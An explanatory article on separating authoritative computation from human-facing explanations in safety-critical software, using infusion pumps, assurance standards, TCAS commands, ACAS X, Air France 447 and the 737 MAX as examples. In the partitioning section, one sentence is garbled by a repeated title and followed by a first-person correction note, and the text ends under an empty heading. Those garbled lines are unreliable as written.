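# Separating authoritative computation from human-facing explanation in safety-critical software

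## The two parts of a safety-critical system and how each is graded

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It flies aircraft, controls drug doses, sets railway signals and shuts down chemical plants. Much of it both works out what the machine should do and shows the people nearby what the machine is doing and why. Engineers often give these two jobs to separate pieces of software and check one much more rigorously than the other. Whether that is safe depends a good deal on what people do with the information.

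In an invented example, a nurse enters a patient's weight, 60 kg, and a grade for kidney function into a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller. The software allows 0.02 mg per kilogram per hour, which comes to 1.2 mg per hour. Because the patient has weak kidneys, the software limits the dose to 1.0 mg per hour and runs the motor at that rate. The screen shows the rate and a reason, "reduced from 1.2 because of kidney function." The software that calculates the rate and drives the motor is the *authoritative computation*, meaning the software whose output the system acts on, or whose output is the official answer when two outputs disagree. The screen is part of the *explanation layer*, which is everything that tells a person what the authoritative computation did, why, or what to do next. An explanation here can be a bare number or a buzzer as well as prose.

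If the screen showed 10 while the motor ran at 1.0, the patient would still receive 1.0, at least until the nurse reacted to the displayed number. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from that reaction.

### From a bare number to free text

How much of the explanation the pump's designers can test depends on how much freedom they give it. The least free option is a raw value. If the screen shows rates from 0.0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1, it has 100 possible readings, and a tester can check every one. An alarm is only on or off, but it also depends on someone's judgement about where to set the threshold. Testers can try both states and the values just either side of the threshold. They cannot try every sequence of events that might lead to the threshold, or that might make a raw value freeze or arrive late.

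A fixed message is a sentence written in advance that the software selects by a code. A pump with 40 messages needs 40 checks to confirm that each code displays the right sentence, and a pharmacist can read all 40 in an afternoon. A template has slots for the software to fill, such as "Reduced from [rate] to [rate] because of [reason]." With 100 possible values for each rate and five reasons, this template can produce 50,000 sentences. That is too many for a person to read, but a test program can generate them all and compare each one with the data behind it, while a person reviews the wording once. The faults found this way tend to be mundane, such as swapped numbers, a missing unit, or a "not" cut off at the edge of a small screen.

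A language model is a neural network trained to produce text, and nobody can fully specify or test its wording in advance. It writes in word fragments called tokens, and a 50-token passage from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10²³⁵ possible versions. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Comparing the output word by word with a reference answer does not help much, because many wordings are correct and a wrong one may differ from a right one by a single word.

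The remaining option is to test a random sample of outputs. If testers draw *n* outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 error-free samples support a claim of fewer than one error in a thousand, but this relies on the big assumption that the samples resemble the cases the model will handle in use.

A fixed message can pass every display test and still mislead the nurse, either because the authoritative computation sent the wrong code or because the nurse read "limited" as "broken".

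### Three scales of assurance

An *assurance level* is a grade that sets how rigorously developers must build and check software, according to the harm its failure could cause. The grade applies to development rather than to a measured failure rate because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, as hardware does. Software fails because somebody specified or wrote it wrongly, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances recur. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) calls these *systematic failures* in its overview of functional safety and gives them as the reason for having such levels. Measuring very low failure rates is also impractical, since a tester who wanted to see one failure in a billion hours would have to run a single computer for about 114,000 years.

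In aviation the scale comes from DO-178C, a software standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published jointly. Safety engineers first work out how bad a failure would be for the aircraft, which determines the level, from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives that the developer must demonstrate with evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115D* (2017) advises developers to satisfy every objective for the assigned level, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* gives the same advice for Europe.

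Level A has 71 objectives and level B has 69, but the levels differ more in how many objectives someone other than the author must verify. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* puts that number at 30 for level A and 18 for level B. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, counts 33 and 21, which is also a difference of 12.

Testing also gets stricter at higher levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the pump, the limit applies if the kidneys are weak *and* the rate exceeds 1.0, so a level A tester would need one pair of tests in which changing only the kidney grade changes the result and another pair in which changing only the rate does. This kind of measurement is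 nearly useless for a language model. The model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and hardly at all on branches in the code, so generating a few sentences runs almost every line. This is one reason Europe's aviation regulator has proposed separate rules for learned software.

Industry and railways use the *safety integrity level*, or SIL, from IEC 61508. A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a program. The IEC gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, at SIL 2 and with a risk reduction of 150, meaning that it may fail about once in every 150 times it is needed. In another IEC example, a safety function with SIL 1 performance reduces the frequency of a fatal accident by a factor of 80, from about once in 10 years to about once in 800 years. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that engineers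 measure functions needed no more than once a year by their chance of failure on demand, and functions in frequent or continuous use by their failure rate per hour.

IEC 62304 divides medical device software into three classes. According to MathWorks, the class depends on the worst hazardous situation that a malfunction could produce, after accounting for protections outside the software. When choosing the class, developers must assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, complains that manufacturers often overlook that this assumption applies only to choosing the class. Because of the assumption, a pump maker cannot reach a lower class by arguing that a bug is unlikely, but might reach one by adding a mechanical flow limiter.

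| Standard | Grade | What leads to the grade | Figure attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, aircraft | A | Catastrophic failure: deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 objectives |
| | B | Hazardous failure: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to cope | 69 objectives |
| | C | Major failure: a large loss of safety margin or much extra work for the crew | 62 objectives |
| | D | Minor failure: a slight loss of margin or slight extra work | 26 objectives |
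| | E | No effect on safety | 0 objectives |
| IEC 61508, industry and railways | SIL 4 | Risk must fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour |
| | SIL 3 | Factor of 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| | SIL 2 | Factor of 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| | SIL 1 | Factor of 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| IEC 62304, medical devices | C | Death or serious injury possible | No rate |
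| | B | Lesser injury possible | No rate |
| | A | No unacceptable risk once outside protections count | No rate |

A is the strictest grade in an aircraft but the least strict in a medical device. The scales also can't be reliably converted into one another. DO-178C grades how bad a failure would be, whereas a SIL depends on how much risk remains after other protections are taken into account, so a plant where an accident could kill dozens may still need only a SIL 1 function. Rapita Systems lists target failure rates for the aviation levels, from one in 100,000 per flight hour at level C to one in a billion at level A. These targets apply to aircraft-level failures, and DO-178C offers no method for calculating a failure rate for the software alone.

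The SIL bands also give a rough idea of what sampling could establish about the reliability of generated text. If every wrong explanation counts as a failure on demand, 300 samples without an error would match the strict end of SIL 1, and the strict end of SIL 4 would take 300,000. Sampling could therefore be practical at the lowest level. But IEC 61508 also prescribes how developers specify, design and review the software, and a company that buys in a language model would struggle to produce evidence of that process at any level.

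All three are the current editions as of December 2026, and two are under revision. DO-178C dates from 2011. EUROCAE's *WG-117* page, which covers the aviation software group, lists new versions only of companion documents, with target dates in 2029 and 2030. RTCA (2026) is also preparing a supplement on commercial and open-source software, which could matter for explanation layers because they tend to contain a lot of bought-in code. According to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026), a committee member asked in December 2025 whether off-the-shelf software could reach a high level of criticality, and the American and European regulators both replied that they needed more information.

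Voting on a third edition of the first part of IEC 61508, which would replace the 2010 edition, closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. This catalogue entry also mentions a clarification about artificial intelligence in the scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the new edition. The version of IEC 62304 in force is the 2006 text with a 2015 amendment. A second edition is still in committee drafts, and the Johner Institute thinks publication may slip to 2029. The draft would merge classes B and C into a single stricter level, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

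### Why engineers separate the parts

On all three scales, a component's level depends largely on the worst failure it can cause, whatever its designers meant it to do. HSE applies the same reasoning to whole systems, and counts everything a safety function needs in order to work, including utilities, as safety related. The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), guidance on electronic cockpit displays, gives the example of a window manager, a program that controls what appears where on a screen divided into windows. If any window holds level A information, the window manager should be level A too, although it computes nothing about the flight.

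If the code that draws the pump's screen shares memory with the code that calculates the dose, a stray write from a font routine could change the dose. The font routine therefore needs the same safety class as the dose calculation, and the whole program needs the strictest treatment.

Separation is the way out of this, and the obvious reason for it is cost. Every objective in the table above means documents, reviews and tests, and screen code is often bulky. A small core is also easier to get right. The IEC cites an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, mostly a matter of chemical plant and machinery, which traced 44% of them to the specification. Fewer requirements leave fewer places for that to happen. The same study attributed 20% to changes made after the system entered service, which bears on another reason for separation: people want to change screens. They translate them, enlarge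 the type and reword the messages that confuse everyone, and none of this should reopen the dose calculation. *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026) likewise expects *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026)

 

[Correction: I garbled the sentence above by repeating the title. It should read: "*Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026) likewise expects modular design to lower the cost of recertification."]

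Engineers can claim these benefits only if they show that a fault on the screen side cannot reach the core. *Partitioning* is the set of measures that stop a fault in one software component from corrupting or delaying another. It covers memory, processor time and communication.

For memory, the processor holds a table of the addresses that each partition may use. If the screen code tries to write anywhere else, the hardware blocks the write and the operating system stops or restarts the screen code. For time, the operating system follows a fixed schedule. In every 100 milliseconds, the dose calculation might get 60 and the screen code 30. A hardware timer interrupts the screen code when its time is up, even if it is stuck in a loop. For communication, the core sends messages of a fixed size and format through a channel that the screen code can only read. The core never waits for a reply,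 so a screen failure cannot delay it.

Even with partitioning, processor cores that share a cache or a memory bus can slow each other down, although neither can access the other's data. The software that enforces the partitions needs the same level as the most critical software inside them, for the same reason as the window manager. The FAA expects the safety assessment to describe and justify any partitioning that a display system relies on.

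Partitioning also does not stop a wrong explanation from harming the patient through the nurse's actions, even when memory stays isolated and the authoritative computation is correct. Suppose the screen wrongly gives a blocked line as the reason for the reduced rate. The nurse might flush the line and make up the shortfall with an injection, for a patient whose kidneys cannot clear the added dose.

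### Missing information and misleading information

A screen can fail by going blank or by showing *misleading information*, a plausible but wrong indication that gives the user no sign that it is wrong. The FAA grades the two failures separately. In its examples, losing all the primary displays of attitude (the aircraft's pitch and roll) ranks as major to hazardous, while misleading attitude information on both primary displays ranks as catastrophic.

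Pilots who lose a display know it and turn to the standby instrument, but a convincing wrong display gives them no reason to check anything else. *Degraded Flight Instrument Display*, a guidance article for flight crews, describes a failed screen as among the simplest problems, since the data usually moves to another screen automatically. It says unreliable airspeed or altitude is more dangerous and can be harder to spot.

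The severity of a display failure depends on whether the crew has something else to rely on and can tell that they need it, so misleading information is not always worse than lost information. In the FAA examples, losing every attitude display, including the standby, is also catastrophic, while misleading attitude on the standby alone is only major.

This is why designers often turn misleading information into missing information. The FAA recommends monitoring the primary flight data and removing a value, or putting an X through it, if the monitor detects an error. A different processor from the one that produced the bad value should remove it. The FAA also suggests checking sensor data for range, staleness and validity. These checks work well for numbers, but a generated sentence has no range to check and can be just as fluent when it is false.

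The attitude examples also show that explanation layers do not automatically qualify for a lower standard. An attitude display moves no control surface, but it can need level A because of what pilots do when they believe it.

Sometimes designers also count a check by a person as one of the system's protections in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. This is called a *credited human check*. The FAA accepts crew action as a way to limit the effects of a failure, but wants the crew to have information they can use to detect it, which makes the display part of the protection. On Britain's Cambrian line, a signalling display used in such a check showed speed limits that the trains never received.

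A check of this kind provides little protection if the person and the machine depend on the same faulty source. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables two protections assumed to be independent. If the nurse types 90 kg for a patient who weighs 60 kg, the pump and the on-screen explanation both use the wrong weight, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

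## Airborne collision avoidance: commands with almost no explanation

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects aircraft near an airliner and advises the pilots how to avoid hitting them. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. TCAS II, the version on large airliners, gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* warns that another aircraft is getting close. A *resolution advisory* is a command to change or hold the vertical speed, given with almost no explanation.

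In most aircraft, TCAS cannot move the controls. Its command has no effect until a pilot hears it, believes it and acts on it, so the protection depends on an explanation layer only a few words long.

### From a radio reply to a command

TCAS sends out a radio signal, about once a second when traffic is near, and the transponders on other aircraft reply. The delay gives the distance, and the reply usually includes the altitude. From successive replies the computer works out how fast the distance is shrinking, then estimates the time left until the closest approach, which engineers call tau:

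tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

Two airliners meeting head-on at 35,000 feet might close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS II, the traffic advisory at that altitude comes 48 seconds before closest approach and the resolution advisory 35 seconds before. At this closing speed, the aircraft would be 12 and 8.75 nautical miles apart. The computer makes a similar time calculation for altitude, and both times must be under the threshold before it issues an advisory.

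Tau fails when aircraft converge slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, another aircraft could be 0.2 miles away and still have a tau of 36 seconds. TCAS therefore also has fixed limits, which at this altitude are 1.1 miles horizontally and 700 feet vertically.

Next, the computer chooses whether to climb or descend. It models both manoeuvres, assuming that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g* to 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest approach, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the other direction gives enough separation, which is 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude. It then normally selects the gentlest command that achieves this separation.

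If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two computers coordinate by radio. The first to choose "up" sends a message restricting the other to "down". If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The computers keep checking the result, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse a command if either aircraft does something unexpected.

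The crew hears "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". On many displays a red band covers the vertical speeds to avoid and a green band the speeds to fly. The traffic display shows the other aircraft as a red square with its relative altitude, which is the closest the pilots get to a reason. They don't see tau, the predicted separations, or the manoeuvre the computer rejected.

In the head-on example, the traffic advisory comes 13 seconds before the command, which gives the crew a little time to look for the other aircraft.

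RTCA's DO-185B and its European equivalent, EUROCAE's ED-143, set the requirements for the logic and displays of the current version of TCAS II, 7.1. The FAA published a technical standard order, TSO-C119c, and an advisory circular, AC 20-151A, for certifying the equipment on aircraft.

### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

TCAS commands often require a crew only to climb or descend more slowly. In version 6.04a, the spoken command for this was "Reduce climb, reduce climb" or "Reduce descent, reduce descent". Version 7.0, which RTCA approved in 1997, replaced both with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to reduce the vertical speed, but the new phrase left out the word "reduce". Pilots had to learn from the coloured bands that they had to slow the climb or descent, and to what permitted rate, which could be 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute.

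EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, monitored version 7.0 from its introduction in Europe in 2000. SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many recorded events in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. In one, described in Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, the pilot of an Airbus A319 climbing to 26,000 feet responded by climbing much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft. In some of these encounters, the other crew kept the aircraft apart by correctly following a "Climb" or "Descend" command.

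Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", and the designers changed the computation to match. Version 7.0 might have let an aircraft keep climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, but version 7.1 changes that limit to zero before the pilot sees it. The designers accepted a slightly less efficient manoeuvre so that two words could describe it correctly. The FAA acknowledges that the zero limit is stricter than necessary and says the purpose was to make the intention unmistakable.

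RTCA approved the new standard in June 2008, and EUROCAE approved it that September. Europe phased in a mandate from 1 March 2012, and by 1 December 2015 it covered all civil turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passenger seats.

To validate version 7.1, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters based on US traffic, with various combinations of equipment and pilot response. The new version lowered the risk overall. These runs tested the logic much more than the wording, because a simulated pilot cannot misunderstand a phrase.

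Radar data provide better evidence on the wording. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 12 months of data gathered before mid-2020 in the busiest European airspace. They measured each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the command and scored the pilots in two ways. The strict method compares that speed with the required one. The adjusted method allows for reaction time and for how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

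| Command | Number | Followed, strict | Followed, adjusted | Opposite, strict | Opposite, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 0.1% |

Under the strict method, "Level off" appears to produce almost as many opposite responses as correct ones, mostly because of the timing. In one group of these cases, the average vertical speed when the command was issued was above 2,100 feet per minute. A pilot who waits five seconds and then responds exactly as the standard assumes would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the command. The adjusted method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction, which happened in one of 759 cases.

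There is no comparable figure for the old phrase, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, widespread confusion about what "Level off" means seems unlikely, given the figure of one in 759.

### Überlingen and the rule on precedence

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. Seconds later the two TCAS computers issued coordinated commands, "climb" for the Tupolev and "descend" for the 757. The 757 crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided about half a minute after the TCAS commands,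 and all 71 people on board died.

The controller had given the Tupolev crew a reason and TCAS had not, although the crew had access to its traffic display. The lack of a reason was at most one factor in the collision. The rules of the time were unclear about which command took priority, and the controller did not know what TCAS had advised. TCAS version 7.0 also did not reliably reverse a command when both aircraft were climbing or descending together and only one crew was obeying. Version 7.1 added a check for this situation. The FAA links the change to Überlingen and to a near-collision in Japan in 2001, in which a crew had also manoeuvred against the displayed command.

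In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. *Resolution advisories* (2025), published by the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, repeats this obligation. In the United States, a controller who learns that a crew is responding to an advisory must not issue instructions that contradict it. These rules make TCAS the authoritative computation in a conflict, so a crew does not have to compare the reasons for each instruction to decide which to follow.

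### ACAS X: a table of costs

The FAA has developed a successor, ACAS X, which replaces many of the hand-written rules with tables computed before any aircraft uses them. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* credits the design of the tables to Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos.

The designers first describe an encounter with a few numbers, such as the altitude difference, the two vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the command already in force. They assign a very large cost to a near-collision and smaller costs to alerting the crew or reversing a command. They also estimate how likely the aircraft are to move in various ways over the next second. The computer then works backwards from the closest approach, filling in the table with this rule:

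cost of a command now = its immediate cost + the average, over the possible next situations, of the lowest cost available there

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. Without an alert, the chance of a near-collision is 0.3%, so the expected penalty is 30. "Climb" cuts the chance to 0.1%, for an expected penalty of 10 + 10 = 20, while "Descend" cuts it to 0.15%, for 15 + 10 = 25. ACAS X would choose "Climb". In flight, the computer's measurements don't establish the exact situation, so it averages the table's entries over the situations that fit them.

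For TCAS II, an engineer could explain a command by saying that climbing should give 650 feet of separation and descending only 400. For ACAS X, the explanation would be that climbing has a lower average penalty across a huge number of possible futures, including some in which the system later changes its command. A pilot could do nothing with that explanation, or with the fact that a different penalty for false alarms might have led to another command in exactly the same geometry.

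However, the older TCAS logic is less transparent than the example suggests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that fixing the logic for one type of encounter often unexpectedly makes it worse in others. An engineer can trace an individual decision through the rules and still struggle to predict how the whole system will behave.

Formal verification offers a different kind of reason. Instead of asking why the table prefers a command, researchers derive the region of situations in which a command is safe, and prove it mathematically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem as follows, with *L* for the safe region:

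(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\*] *nocol*

If the aircraft start in the safe region, and in every cycle of command, acceleration and motion the system either keeps its command or issues a new one that passes the same test, the aircraft never collide. The proof relies on assumptions, for example about the pilot's reaction time.

In 2015, the researchers who wrote the original proof compared the safe regions with a development version of the ACAS X table and found situations where the table's command conflicted with the theorem. This gave the developers specific cases to examine, which a list of costs would not have done. Such a comparison can also give engineers a short, checkable reason why a command is safe, even when they can't explain why the table chose it.

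A neural network, which is harder to inspect, may replace the table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes work by Julian and Kochenderfer, who trained a network that approximates the table, to save storage and computing time. Other researchers have explored formal methods for checking such networks.

### Whether a reason would help

The best argument for leaving out the reasons is that listening to them would leave the aircraft less time to move. In the head-on example, a crew that responds exactly as TCAS assumes moves about 710 feet vertically in 35 seconds. At 1,500 feet per minute, each second of delay reduces that movement by 25 feet. Five more seconds spent listening to a reason would cut it to about 585 feet, just under TCAS's 600-foot target at that altitude. Near the ground, where the warning may be only 15 seconds, the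 same delay would cut the movement from about 210 feet to 85.

A crew can also do little to check a reason in that time. US rules on clinical software rest on a similar assumption about doctors in emergencies. The argument for omitting the reason is weaker for alerts that don't tell people what to do, and crews on Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX faced alerts that didn't name a cause.

Giving commands with almost no explanation could lead pilots to ignore those they don't understand or trust, and many commands do go unfollowed. The adjusted radar figures above give an overall compliance rate of 55%. In the United States, an official quoted by NBAA (2012), the business aviation association, put compliance at 65 to 70% for advisories that require a manoeuvre. Pilots report higher compliance. In a survey of 3,800 pilots for EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA not followed*, 15% of advisories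 went unfollowed.

These rates don't show a general refusal to obey. In the radar data, about 90% of crews had changed their vertical speed in the required direction or were already flying at or beyond the required rate. Many were slow or hesitant. "Climb" and "Descend" also had the worst compliance, although they could hardly be clearer.

In the survey, the most common reason given for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. FAA guidance permits this exception if the sighting is definite, but ICAO's rule permits an exception only if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see the traffic in time. They mention a common view that pilots delay a "Level off" until they reach the altitude the controller assigned. TCAS has no information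 about that altitude. A spoken reason such as "traffic 1,000 feet above" might only convince such a crew that they already have the situation under control.

The radar study did not investigate why crews failed to comply, so it cannot rule out that reasons would help some of them, but it suggests that a longer message during the encounter is unlikely to help. Designers have had better options than lengthening the message. After finding that pilots ignored most initial commands to reverse an existing climb or descent, they changed the logic in version 7.0 to issue fewer of them. Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes functions that prevent some alerts and let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

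More recent incident data are somewhat reassuring about the system as a whole, though they don't measure compliance. In *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, Blajev (2025) analysed serious European incidents from 2024. In the en-route group, 62 got past the controllers' defences, and TCAS and the crew's response to it resolved 31 of them. Another 13 needed no avoidance. Seventeen of the remaining 18 began with an aircraft entering restricted airspace, and the other involved a flight without a working transponder.

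Reasons could still help after landing, when reading them can no longer delay a maneuver. This would require a good *decision record*, a structured, machine-readable account of the inputs, rules and result behind one decision. The messages TCAS sends to ground stations are too incomplete for this. They have no timestamp, and for "Monitor vertical speed" commands they omit the speed limit, so Michalski and Drozdowski could not judge whether crews had complied with 144 of the advisories in their data.

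## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: crews who were not told what the computers had detected

Unlike a TCAS command, which tells pilots what to do, most other cockpit alerts report that something has changed, and the crew has to work out why and choose a checklist. On Air France 447, the computers detected the underlying fault but displayed only its consequences. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could have revealed a faulty sensor, but on most of the fleet a programming error kept the result off the screen.

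### What the computers on Air France 447 detected

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Two copilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority.

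The A330 measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. The faster the aircraft flies, the higher the pressure in the tube. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, so the measured pressure dropped, and so did the calculated speed. In the BEA's worked example, an A330 flies at Mach 0.8 with a displayed speed of 272 knots. If a blockage cuts the calculated Mach number to 0.3, the displayed speed falls to 97 knots, the altitude reads about 300 feet low, and the computers calculate a 249-knot tailwind instead of the actual 30-knot headwind.

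The flight management computers, one of two groups of computers that reacted, run the autopilot and compare each of three air data sources with the other two. If fewer than two sources are valid, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnect.

The flight control computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. They normally use the middle of the three measured airspeeds. If one speed strays too far from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject them as well. The computers also react if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second, a drop that would require a real deceleration of about 1.6 *g*. According to the BEA, this monitoring is meant to detect the blockage of several Pitot probes.

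The flight control computers then switched from normal law to alternate law. These control laws are sets of rules that link the stick to the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Normal law prevents this even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law, the pilots had only a stall warning.

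The crew's main source of information about failures was the ECAM, a screen that lists faults and often the actions to take. It has room for seven lines of messages, and more urgent messages push others out of view.

| What the computers had detected | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|
| The measured airspeeds disagreed | Messages that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off |
| Several speeds had dropped suddenly, a sign of blocked probes | A message that alternate law was active and protections were lost |
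| No reliable speed from which to calculate the limits | A small red "SPD LIM" flag beside the speed scale, and no stall-speed marker |
| The angle of attack was above the stall-warning threshold | "Stall, stall", a cricket sound and a general warning light |
| All measured speeds were below 60 knots, so the angle of attack was invalid | The stall warning stopped |

The ECAM displayed no message that the airspeed was unreliable. It showed a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum. The BEA suggests that this could make crews think the main danger was flying too fast, and a pilot who fears that may raise the nose almost by instinct. The aircraft was in fact climbing and losing speed.

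### A warning that stopped and guidance that came back

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51. It stopped at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, up from about 6 when the warning began.

The stall warning stopped because of a deliberate rule in the software. The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so the computers disregard them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false warnings. But in a deep stall, the crew could not tell whether the warning had stopped because the aircraft was no longer stalled or because the computers had no valid data.

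When the copilot who was flying lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the data became valid and the stall warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. The BEA thinks it was already too late to recover by the time the captain returned, so the warning's behaviour probably didn't decide the outcome, but it made the situation much harder for the captain to understand.

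The flight director, two green bars on the main display that show the pilot how to pitch and roll, caused a different problem. The bars disappeared when the speed data became invalid, but the function stayed switched on, so they returned as soon as two sources had agreed for about a second. The autopilot and automatic thrust stayed off until a pilot pressed a button.

Before the failure, the flight director's target was to hold altitude. When its bars returned at 2:10:26, the target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The bars disappeared and returned again, and four seconds before the long stall warning they began showing guidance for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, although a pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The BEA could not establish that the copilot followed the bars, but it argues that their disappearance and return made them more believable, because a pilot could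 assume that the computers displayed them only when they were valid.

### Whether naming the fault would have helped

Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds." Neither pilot then called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which requires the crew to switch off the automatic systems, including the flight director, and fly with known settings of pitch and thrust. The failure looked quite different from the one in their simulator training a few months earlier, when the speeds had disagreed without setting off any ECAM messages.

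The BEA compared reports from 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the unreliable airspeed procedure. Some said that the number of warnings made it hard to choose a procedure. A message that named unreliable airspeed would have pointed them directly to the right checklist.

The case for such a message is weaker in the first few seconds. Within about ten seconds the copilot had raised the nose to 11 degrees, before anyone could have read a list of faults and acted on it. In a simulation without his stick movements, the aircraft gradually rolled but its pitch and altitude changed little. Neither copilot had received high-altitude training in manual flying or in this procedure.

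The long stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. For part of that time the other copilot was reading out ECAM messages that did not help, and an altitude alert sounded for 34 seconds. A clear diagnosis might have freed him to watch the climb. The BEA includes the lack of a display showing what the computers had detected among the factors that explain the accident, together with training, surprise and poor task-sharing, but does not estimate how much it mattered.

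Its recommendations dealt with each of these display problems. It asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for when this kind of monitoring detects a fault, and to review how the stall warning behaves at very low speeds. It also asked when a stall warning should have its own visual indication, whether pilots should have to re-engage the flight director themselves, and how to stop the flight director from giving unsuitable guidance in a stall. The recommendation on the dedicated warning had been closed by February 2019, with the response rated "partially adequate", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

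### MCAS and the sensor comparison it did not use

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one alone could trigger MCAS.

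Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots could interrupt each movement with their trim switches, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after its left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right.

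Comparing the two angle-of-attack readings would have revealed both faults, and the MAX had software to do this. An AOA DISAGREE alert was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays when the readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But this comparison was part of the explanation layer, and MCAS, the authoritative computation, did not use it. MCAS acted on one faulty sensor, so it would have kept pushing the nose down even if the alert had worked. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.

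### How a display fix disabled the alert

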